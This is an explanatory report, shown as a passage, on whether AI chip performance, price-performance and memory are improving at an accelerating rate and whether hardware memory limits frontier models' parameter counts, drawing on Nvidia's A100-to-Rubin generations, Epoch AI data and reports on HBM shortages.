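# Is AI hardware growth still accelerating, and does it limit how many parameters frontier models have?

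## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies train these models on thousands of specialised chips and then run them on the same kind of chip, so people who forecast AI progress pay close attention to how fast the chips improve. They often assume that AI hardware growth is still accelerating and that hardware is the main limit on how many parameters the leading models have.

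The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a strong claim for acceleration in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. He wrote that computing power per dollar grows exponentially and that "the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility that hardware limits model size in an interview with Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was rumoured to have more than a trillion parameters, and Patel remarked that significantly larger models had appeared only in the six months before the interview. He asked whether developers had simply been waiting for machines with enough memory.

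Either claim could be true without the other. Chips could be improving more slowly than before and still limit how large a model can be, or they could be improving faster while developers keep models small because of cost or data.

### Parameters, training compute and memory

A parameter is a number that a model adjusts during training. Most parameters are weights, which the model multiplies by incoming signals before adding up the results. A layer that connects 1,024 inputs to 4,096 outputs needs a weight for every pair, or about 4.2 million weights. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, counts all the learnable weights plus the biases (constants that the model adds to those sums). Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, has 70 billion parameters.

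Llama 2 is a dense model, which means that every token passes through all 70 billion parameters. Many recent models use a mixture of experts instead. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes how this design works. In each layer, several parallel sub-networks ("experts") replace one large block. A small component, the router, scores every expert for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

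Such a model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ratio of total to active parameters, about 33 for V4-Pro, is the model's sparsity. The distinction matters here because total parameters determine how much memory a model occupies, while active parameters influence how much arithmetic it takes to run, as *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) notes.

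Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, explains how to count them. Using a parameter once takes a multiplication and an addition, so two FLOP. In training, the model also makes a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again. The sum is six FLOP per active parameter per token:

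training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, this formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, it gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴. V4-Pro has 23 times as many parameters in total as Llama 2 70B but took about 12 times the training compute. All of that increase in compute comes from the additional data, since V4-Pro uses fewer parameters per token.

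An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Meta trained Llama 2 on Nvidia's A100, which can perform about 312 trillion operations per second at its peak. Training runs typically reach only 30–50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI, because chips spend time waiting for data. A second way to estimate training compute is therefore to multiply the chip-hours by the peak speed and the share of it that the run achieved. For Llama 2 70B, this gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, within 10% of the other estimate.

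The A100 figure is for numbers that take up 16 bits each. The number format is the count of bits per number, and developers now also use 8-bit and 4-bit formats. V4-Pro's parameters would fill 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits. Using fewer bits usually speeds up arithmetic too. However, although DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's expert weights in 4 bits, existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster at peak than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

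While a model runs, its parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the accelerator. A server with eight of Nvidia's Hopper chips has 640 gigabytes of HBM. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up a terabyte, which is more than that server can hold. At 4 bits each they take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves 140 for everything else.

Most of "everything else" is the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation that the model rereads for each new token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the main part of that model's cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as its predecessor's, after a redesign. At that size, a conversation of a million tokens takes up 0.9 gigabytes, and a hundred of them at once take up 89 gigabytes. So a company that serves many users cannot use all its HBM for parameters.

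A scale-up system is a group of accelerators linked closely enough to serve a model as one machine, such as eight chips in a server or 72 in one of Nvidia's newer racks. Links that leave the group are about eight times slower, according to Pope. The group's total memory therefore matters more for model size than the memory of a single chip.

### Growth and acceleration

A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, but it does not accelerate in the sense that matters for a forecast. Its yearly growth factor stays at 2. Acceleration means that the factor itself rises. Three invented series, each starting at 1, show the difference:

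| | Steady (2x, 2x, 2x) | Accelerating (2x, 3x, 4x) | Slowing (4x, 3x, 2x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Year 3 | 8 | 24 | 24 |

The steady series curves upward on an ordinary chart because it adds 1, then 2, then 4. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal multiples, it is a straight line, and only the accelerating series curves upward. If H is the quantity and g = d(ln H)/dt is its growth rate, growth means g > 0 and acceleration means dg/dt > 0.

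People easily confuse accelerating growth with steady exponential growth. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* calls the history of chips one of "steadily and predictably accelerating improvements", but cites Moore's law, under which the number of transistors for a given price doubles about every two years. That is growth by a constant factor of about 1.41 a year.

Comparisons with Moore's law have a related problem. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's systems were progressing "way faster than Moore's Law", according to TechSpot. His claim is about how high the growth factor is, not whether it is rising. In the table, the slowing series grows faster than the steady one in every year shown, even though its growth factor falls throughout.

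Kurzweil, by contrast, did mean acceleration. He held that computing's price-performance took three years to double at the beginning of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year when he wrote. Those doubling times correspond to yearly factors of 1.26, 1.41 and 2. He added that the number of chips was also growing exponentially, but if that growth is steady, it makes total computing power grow faster without making its growth accelerate. For example, if chips improve 1.5x a year and manufacturers make twice as many each year, the total computing power they produce grows 3x every year.

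Price-performance also improves in spurts, as buyers move to each new generation of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. Measurements that start just before a new generation arrives will show an acceleration that may disappear over a longer period.

### What "hardware" refers to

"Hardware is improving" can refer to at least six quantities. Speed per chip is the number of operations an accelerator performs each second. Price-performance is the speed that a dollar of chip spending buys. Memory has both a capacity and a bandwidth (how fast the chip can read it). The others are the number of chips sold, their total computing power, and the money companies spend on them.

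Some of these are related by arithmetic. The computing power that companies buy in a year equals their spending on chips times price-performance. If spending doubles while price-performance stays the same, computing power also doubles, and a chart of it looks like technical progress even though the chips are no better value. Price-performance can also fall while speed per chip rises, as when a new chip is twice as fast but costs three times as much.

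Nvidia's H100, for example, does arithmetic faster than the older A100, but Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that the largest training run the H100 can handle efficiently is smaller, because its memory bandwidth and its links to other chips improved less than its arithmetic speed. The H100 was therefore a 3x improvement, a 2x improvement, or a step back, depending on which quantity is measured. Epoch AI's dashboard lists separate growth factors, from about 1.5x a year for performance per dollar to 5x for the training compute of frontier models, and the 5x also reflects more chips and longer training runs.

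### Three senses of "limit"

A limit can be a physical ceiling, a size that developers cannot exceed with a given technology, however much they spend. For example, as developers spread a training run over more and more chips, moving data starts to take longer than the arithmetic, and each useful operation costs more. A developer with enough money could keep scaling up, but Epoch AI's analysis of data movement finds that network latency, the delay before a message from one chip reaches another, eventually caps the size of the run.

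A limit can also be a cost above which nobody would build or serve the model. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the hardware of late 2024 could probably serve a model of around 100 trillion parameters, at 10–20 tokens per second and $3,000 per million output tokens. OpenAI was charging $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so the larger model would have needed customers willing to pay 300 times as much.

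Finally, there is the binding constraint, the limit that a developer reaches first at a given date. Suppose that a company has enough training compute for a model of 3 trillion parameters and enough memory to serve 5 trillion, but that its customers will only pay for 2 trillion. It builds the 2-trillion model, and doubling the memory changes nothing. If customers later become willing to pay for 6 trillion, training compute becomes the binding constraint, at 3 trillion, and extra memory still changes nothing. (Real limits are softer than this, since a developer can accept a slower model in exchange for a larger one.)

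Patel's question about waiting for memory is best read as a question about what limits parameter counts. Pope answered that the cost of computing limits active parameters and the size of the scale-up system limits total parameters. A company can still serve a model too big for one system by splitting its layers over several, in a pipeline that each token passes through in turn, so the memory limit is not a physical ceiling. Pope called splitting a model this way "a massive hassle" and said that companies do not do it much when serving models, partly because a trillion-parameter model already fits easily in one of the newer racks. Memory is therefore not the limit for a model of that size on that rack.

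### Why forecasters count parameters

A model's parameter count is tied to its hardware needs. Total parameters times bytes per parameter gives the memory needed, and active parameters are part of the formula for training compute. For some years, parameter counts also rose along with capability. Erdil describes a roughly thousandfold increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and another tenfold increase to GPT-4. If that trend had continued, it would have led to models with nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, he estimates that the leading models shrank to around a tenth of GPT-4's size. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion.

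DeepSeek's models show the same thing within one company and one year. The base version of V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, is comparable to that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data. It also trained V4.1-Flash on more data, 45 trillion tokens compared with 33 trillion for V4-Pro. After further training, V4.1-Flash reasons about as well as Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that NVIDIA lists at 2.8 trillion parameters, five times as many as V4.1-Flash has.

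A model's parameter count also depends on what is included. V4.1-Flash is about a third the size of V4-Pro if we count only the 552 billion parameters in its main network, but nearly half the size if we add the 196 billion in a separate memory module. Its number of active parameters also varies, because it uses 8 billion per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

Larger models still seem to have more knowledge. The smallest V4 model, V4-Flash, trailed V4-Pro on tests of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its having fewer parameters. It reached comparable results on reasoning when it could use more thinking tokens. V4.1-Flash also still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

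## Are AI chips and their memory improving faster than before?

AI chips are still improving quickly, but by most measurements the rate of improvement is fairly steady rather than rising. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, raised 16-bit arithmetic speed by a smaller factor than either of the previous two generations did, and a Rubin chip has no more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than the chip it replaces. Its 4-bit speed rose much more, and Nvidia's headline figures for the chip are mostly for 4-bit arithmetic.

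Nvidia's chips are convenient for tracking progress because they account for most spending on AI hardware. The recent generations are Ampere (the A100, 2020), Hopper (the H100, 2022), Blackwell (the GB200 in 2024 and an upgraded GB300 in 2025) and Rubin, which began shipping in volume in October 2026.

### Arithmetic speed at a fixed number format

A fair comparison holds the number format fixed, because chips process numbers with fewer bits faster. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, used Epoch AI's hardware database and found that 16-bit speed had risen by 36% a year, which means it doubled every 2.3 years. He attributes this to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Formats with fewer bits and tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once) provided further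 gains.

A single fitted rate cannot reveal acceleration, since it spreads the growth evenly over the whole period. Going generation by generation gives a rough test. The speeds below are the peaks in Nvidia's specifications, per chip, in quadrillions of operations per second:

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 54 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
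| Large pieces of silicon (dies) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit speed | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed | – | 2 | 5 | about 17 |
| 4-bit speed | – | – | 10 | 35 (training), 50 (inference) |

At 16 bits, the H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100, and the GB200 was 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Wccftech lists Rubin at 4 quadrillion operations per second, which would make it only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. If each step took two years, yearly growth slowed from a factor of about 1.8 to 1.6 and then to 1.3. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), which compares the Rubin rack with the GB300 rack, puts the gain in arithmetic speed at anywhere from 1.6x to 5x.

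Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew about 42% a year on average, close to Rahman's long-run figure. Nvidia seems to have been well ahead of the trend in the early 2020s and to have dropped a little below it since.

Three steps by one company are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, though. Nvidia could probably have made Rubin faster at 16 bits. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to narrower formats as new hardware supports them, so a chip designer has good reason to use extra transistors for those formats instead.

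### Where the headline gains come from

Nvidia advertises much larger improvements than 1.6x. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*, the company says that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell at 4-bit inference (running a finished model) and 3.5 times as fast at 4-bit training, with only 1.6 times as many transistors. Rubin is up to 25 times as fast as the H100 when each chip uses its narrowest number format, but four times as fast when both use 16 bits. Narrower formats, and the circuits that Nvidia has devoted to them, therefore account for a factor of about six.

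The rest comes from more transistors, which a designer can get by using more silicon or by packing it more densely. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, describes Rubin as two dies, each as large as chip-making machines can print in one piece. Blackwell also has two such dies, while the H100 has one. Rubin's transistor count is 62% higher than that of the GB300, which has the same number as the GB200, and the increase comes from a denser manufacturing process. These factors multiply to give the headline gain:

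| Source of the gain | H100 to GB200 | GB200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| More silicon | 2x | 1x |
| More transistors per die | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| More 16-bit speed per transistor | 1x | 1x |
| Narrower formats and circuits for them | 2x | 2.2x (training), 3.1x (inference) |
| Headline gain | 5x | 3.5x (training), 5x (inference) |

The third row shows that each billion transistors performs about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second on all three chips. So Nvidia has raised 16-bit speed since the H100 only by adding transistors.

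More silicon also needs more power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a GB200 chip up to 1,200, so the GB200 chip is 2.5x as fast at 16-bit calculations but only about 1.5x as fast per watt.

Moving from 8-bit numbers on the H100 to 4-bit numbers on the GB200 doubled how many the chip could process, because each number is half as wide. Rubin's narrowest arithmetic is still 4-bit, so its gain must come from something else. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain that Rubin's tensor cores do twice as much 8-bit and 4-bit work as those in the GB200's Blackwell chips, mainly because they multiply blocks of numbers that are twice as long in one dimension.

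Rubin can also double the rate of multiplication by keeping two of every four intermediate values (activations) and setting the others to zero. This may partly explain why Nvidia quotes a higher 4-bit speed for inference than for training. Nvidia included a similar feature for weights in the A100, but according to Ibarra and colleagues nobody used it, because it required pruning and retraining the model. The new version needs no retraining, but Nvidia has not published data on how it affects accuracy, and discarding half of the values may well reduce it.

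These gains are real for a developer whose model works well in the narrower format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the relevant figure for it is mostly Rubin's 8-bit speed, which is a little over three times Blackwell's and still far more than 1.6x. The headline figure means very little for a training run that needs 16 bits.

Number formats also cannot keep getting narrower for long. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 doubled the speed each time, and only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. Rubin has a 3-bit mode, which stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Each block of 512 weights shares one table, which brings the total to 3.125 bits per weight. The values in the table are 8-bit numbers, and the chip multiplies them at its 8-bit speed, so the mode saves memory and reading time but does not raise peak arithmetic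 speed.

### How much faster the chips are in use

Peak arithmetic speed is only part of what makes a chip useful. NVIDIA reports that the cloud company CoreWeave got ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a Blackwell rack.

Ibarra and colleagues found that this result depends heavily on the baseline. A company that serves a model can give many users slow answers or a few users fast ones, and the tenfold gain applies at about 150 tokens per second for each user. The tenfold figure also compares Rubin with a GB200 rack running 2025 software. Against a GB300 rack with the software of July 2026, Rubin's advantage per megawatt was close to 2x at up to 100 tokens per second per user and about 4x at 200. It reached 5.4x at 300, but mainly because the GB300 can barely run that fast. Much of the tenfold figure therefore comes from a year of software improvements,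 which Blackwell owners have also received.

CoreWeave ran the test on a pre-production rack, using short conversations and DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that few people still use. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to do better on larger models and longer tasks, which benefit more from its memory, and its software to improve as Blackwell's did. *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (TecStudio, 2026) reports that by October, Nvidia claimed Rubin had 30 times the performance per watt of the GB300 in benchmarks of AI agents. The reported improvement for this generation of chips therefore ranges from 1.6x to 30x, depending on the task, format and baseline.

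The best evidence for a recent acceleration comes from measurements of this broader kind. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Dividing the first by the second removes that growth and suggests that each unit of 8-bit computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Besides arithmetic, Epoch AI's index of capacity to run agents counts memory and communication between chips, which both improved a lot in the same period. But a single year, in which buyers were moving to better chips, can't establish that the rate is rising.

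### Price-performance

People who forecast computing budgets usually care more about price-performance than about speed. Epoch AI estimates price-performance by dividing the total computing performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the number of bits shows no gain.

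On this measure, price-performance rose by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. From these two figures alone, progress would seem to have become four times as fast.

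Buyers switched from H100s to Blackwell chips. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on a GB200 bought 1.76 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, and a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.33 times as much. In the third quarter of 2024, buyers still spent most of their money on H100s and almost none on Blackwell. By the end of 2025, Blackwell took nearly four-fifths of spending. Once most buyers had switched, further switching could raise average performance per dollar only a little. Weighting Epoch AI's figures for each chip by spending gives an increase of 90% from the last quarter of 2024, counting only non-Blackwell chips in that quarter, to the third quarter of 2025, but only 2–3% in the next quarter.

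The average across all chips at each date more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2025, then nearly stopped rising.

In an older estimate, Epoch AI found that the price-performance of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years, or grew by about 39% a year. The new central figure is higher, but its interval of 36% to 66% includes 39%, so the data are compatible with either no change in the rate or a speed-up to 50% or 60%. The new estimate uses only twelve quarters of data, which include one plateau and one jump, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. The two estimates also measure different things, since the older one tracks individual chips by release date and the newer one averages over the chips customers bought.

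A comparison over a longer period suggests a steady rate of improvement. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is a gain of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the average since 2023. The comparison covers only two chips, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, if progress had sped up a lot over the decade, the recent rate should be clearly higher than the long-run one. The doubling time for AI chips is now longer than the one year Kurzweil gave for computers in general.

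Epoch AI's series has some weaknesses that matter here:

- It uses peak speeds, which leave out memory and the links between chips. Those are the parts that made Rubin so much better than its 16-bit speed suggests.
- It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturers, but prices Nvidia's at what customers pay, including Nvidia's large margin. If Google buys more of its own chips, the average improves even if no chip gets better.
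- It keeps one price for most chips throughout, so it misses later discounts.

Epoch AI's series also ends before Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the full cost of owning and running each chip at $1.84 an hour for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. The GB300 performs about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, so Rubin offers 1.5 to 2.2 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the GB300. At 16 bits, Rubin offers about 18% less arithmetic per dollar than the GB200. The series will therefore probably jump again as buyers switch to Rubin, but that jump can't be read as an acceleration until the data also include the plateau that follows.

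### Memory per chip and per system

Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, another SemiAnalysis report, describe three ways to improve HBM's stacks of memory chips. Manufacturers can make each layer denser and its connections faster, add layers to each stack, or put more stacks around the processor. Extra layers add only capacity, while extra stacks add both capacity and bandwidth. Space for more stacks is limited because they have to sit right at the processor's edge, and two of its four edges have to carry other connections.

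The table shows what this has produced so far. The last column is the HBM that a whole scale-up system has for serving a model:

| Chip | HBM per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Chips per scale-up system | HBM per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 8 | 0.64 TB |
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 8 | 0.64 TB |
| GB200 (2024) | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 | 13.8 TB |
| GB300 (2025) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 72 | 20.7 TB |
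| Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 72 | 20.7 TB |

Memory capacity per chip grew 3.6x in six years, or about 24% a year. All of that growth came between 2022 and 2025, so measuring only from the H100 to the GB300 gives 53% a year. Memory bandwidth grew 9.6x over the same six years, or about 46% a year. It rose 1.7x from the A100 to the H100, then 2.4x in each of the next two generations. Bandwidth is growing faster than at the start of the decade, but its growth rate has not risen since the first of those two generations.

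Memory per system, by contrast, increased more than twentyfold from the H100 to the GB200, mostly because Nvidia linked 72 chips instead of 8. It grew by another half with the GB300 and did not grow with Rubin. The fast growth in a trend line through these points would mostly reflect that one change in how Nvidia builds its systems. To repeat it, Nvidia would have to link several hundred chips as closely as it now links 72.

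### Changes to Nvidia's plans in 2026

Nvidia originally planned another large increase in memory. According to Wccftech, its original roadmap had Rubin in 2026 with 288 GB of HBM per chip, followed by Rubin Ultra with four large dies and 1 TB of HBM per chip. A new rack, Kyber, would hold 144 Rubin Ultra chips and about 150 TB of HBM, seven times as much as a Rubin rack has now. Nvidia showed a tray with the four-die chip and its 1 TB of memory at its conference in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

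Doubts about this plan appeared in July. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, wrote that SemiAnalysis expected Kyber to arrive a year late because of problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. Nvidia had reportedly also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. That would leave the company without a proven way to build a scale-up system larger than its current 72-chip rack.

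Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact. Mujtaba (2026) took this as a denial in *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors*. Tom's Hardware received the same reply and pointed out that it left unclear whether the delay was real. A week later, Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of the current Rubin systems but did not address the Kyber reports (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Nvidia's reply sounds more like a refusal to discuss the matter than a denial of a specific date.

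In August, the news site The Information reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra with less memory than planned, some with 192 GB and some with 256 GB. According to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026), Nvidia had intended to use 12-layer stacks of HBM4E, the next generation of the memory, but was now also testing eight-layer stacks and the current HBM4. It was worried that it could not get enough HBM4E in time for a launch in the second half of 2027, and that too many of the 12-layer stacks would be defective. Nvidia had not yet decided on the final specification or price.

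With 192 GB, Rubin Ultra would have a third less memory than the ordinary Rubin chip and less than a fifth of what Nvidia had announced. A 144-chip Kyber rack would hold about 28 TB. If Kyber is late and Nvidia has to use 72-chip racks instead, each would hold 13.8 TB, as much as a GB200 rack held in 2024.

In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was moving towards eight-layer HBM stacks.

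Nvidia also lowered some specifications of the ordinary Rubin chip in October, and it has confirmed this change. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) lists final memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s per chip, down from 22, and 3 TB/s for the links between chips in a rack, down from 3.6. The 4-bit speed stayed the same. In Nvidia's eight-chip Rubin server, total HBM fell from 2.3 to 2 TB and memory bandwidth fell by 26%.

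Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, presented the cut from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s as a retreat. According to TecStudio, Nvidia told reporters that the earlier figures were preliminary targets and that published benchmarks already used the final hardware. Both descriptions are fair, but Nvidia's original roadmap promised only 13 TB/s before the company raised the target to 22, so the chip still has nearly 50% more bandwidth than first planned.

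As of early December 2026, the position is as follows:

| | Announced | Latest figure or report | Has Nvidia confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | Yes |
| HBM in the eight-chip Rubin server | 2.3 TB | 2 TB | Yes |
| Rubin Ultra HBM | 1 TB | 192 GB or 256 GB in tests | No |
| Kyber rack | 2027 | 2028 | No; it says the roadmap is intact |

Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, announced on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month of its current generation, Rubin, in its fastest ramp-up so far. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a Korean journalist's account of his talk, contains nothing new about Rubin Ultra. The smaller memory and the later rack therefore remain unconfirmed, though several outlets have reported them and Nvidia has not clearly contradicted them.

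### Why memory became the scarce part

박 calculates that a thousand racks a month require 576,000 stacks of HBM4. If Nvidia sold the same number of chips with 1 TB of memory each, it would need about 3.6 times as much memory.

Manufacturers cannot easily supply that. They can convert factories from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM needs room for the vertical connections that run through each stack. Patel and colleagues compare two SK Hynix products and find that the ordinary memory fits 85% more data into the same area of silicon than the HBM3. A converted factory therefore produces only a little over half as much memory. More of that memory is also wasted, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but fewer than 90% of 12-layer stacks do.

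SK Hynix plans to double its memory production capacity over the next five years, according to 권. That is about 15% a year, slower than the growth in demand for AI chips. The research firm TrendForce expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027 and thinks it makes chip companies more likely to choose less HBM.

Prices have risen accordingly. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that a Rubin rack costs $9.1 million and that HBM4 could reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027 (reported in Zafar, 2026, *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory*). At that price, the HBM in one rack would cost about $1.1 million. The 1 TB planned for a single Rubin Ultra chip would cost about $54,000, roughly twice what a whole H100 cost in 2025, while 192 GB would cost about $10,000.

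Shorter stacks make sense at such prices because they save money without losing bandwidth. A stack's bandwidth depends on the number and speed of its connections to the processor, which can be the same for an eight-layer stack as for a 12-layer one. The eight-layer stack has a third less memory, so each dollar spent on memory buys up to 50% more bandwidth. The actual gain is smaller because part of a stack's cost is the same at any height. At Rubin's current 3 GB per layer, eight stacks of eight layers would hold 192 GB, one of the sizes Nvidia reportedly tested.

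This fits Wang's explanation for the change, that rising memory costs have made bandwidth efficiency and whole-system economics more important. SemiAnalysis had also predicted a memory cut for Rubin Ultra before The Information's report. The trade can suit a company that wants to produce tokens quickly, because the chip has to reread the active weights and the KV cache for each new token, and bandwidth determines how long that takes.

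Designs with less memory per chip are a worse trade for anyone who wants to serve a very large model. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, notes that cloud companies and AI developers may have to reconsider how many chips they need for such models. They could still get the same total memory by buying more chips. Nvidia has already shown a chip with 1 TB of HBM, so the obstacles to more memory per chip appear to be supply and cost, which could ease if manufacturers expand faster than planned.

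## Investment and the growth of total computing power

The world's AI computing power has grown much faster than individual chips have improved, mainly because companies spend far more on chips each year. That growth was fastest in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. But growth has sped up a little in a few related quantities, including capital spending and the size of the largest data centres.

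### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates sales from revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's revenue among the types of chip, partly using executives' comments when they present results, and divides each share by that chip's estimated price. It then converts the number of each type into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit speed.

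Epoch AI attributes about $23.3 billion of Nvidia's sales in the third quarter of 2025 to the B300, the chip in the GB300 rack. At an estimated $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they add 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Most of these estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two. The growth rates are probably more reliable, because an error of the same proportion in every quarter does not affect them. If Epoch AI set every price 20% too high, its totals would be too low in every quarter but would grow at the same rate. An error in the price of one new chip would distort the growth rates more, because it would start partway through the series. The figures also cover chips sold, some of which are not switched on until weeks or months later.

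### The surge of 2023 and the slowdown after it

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a single trend to all quarterly sales since 2022 and got growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. This averaged a surge in 2023 with the slower growth that followed. When Epoch AI updated the analysis in October, it treated 2023 separately and found growth of 6x a year during the surge and 2.5x a year afterwards.

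Epoch AI attributes the surge to demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Nvidia met with the new H100. The surge looks like an exception, and growth of 2.5x a year seems close to normal. In an older Epoch AI series that covers only Nvidia, the total computing power of the company's chips had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. The comparison is rough because that series measures the accumulated total instead of new sales.

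Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of July. Shipments of Google's chips have recently grown much faster than the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. It shipped about 65% more chips, and they were about 20% faster on average. These figures cover only one quarter and one supplier, so they are weak evidence about the overall trend.

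The slowdown is hard to see in the totals because they are still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier. Companies therefore bought roughly 13 million in 2025. If they buy 2.5 times as many in 2026, they will add 33 million, more than in all previous years combined, and the total will reach 53 million. But the total will have grown by a factor of about 2.7, down from 3 in 2025.

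Each year, total computing power grows by a factor of one plus the ratio of that year's sales to all earlier sales. After a surge in sales, that ratio is high because there are few older chips. It then falls as older chips accumulate, until the total grows only as fast as sales do.

### How much of the growth comes from money

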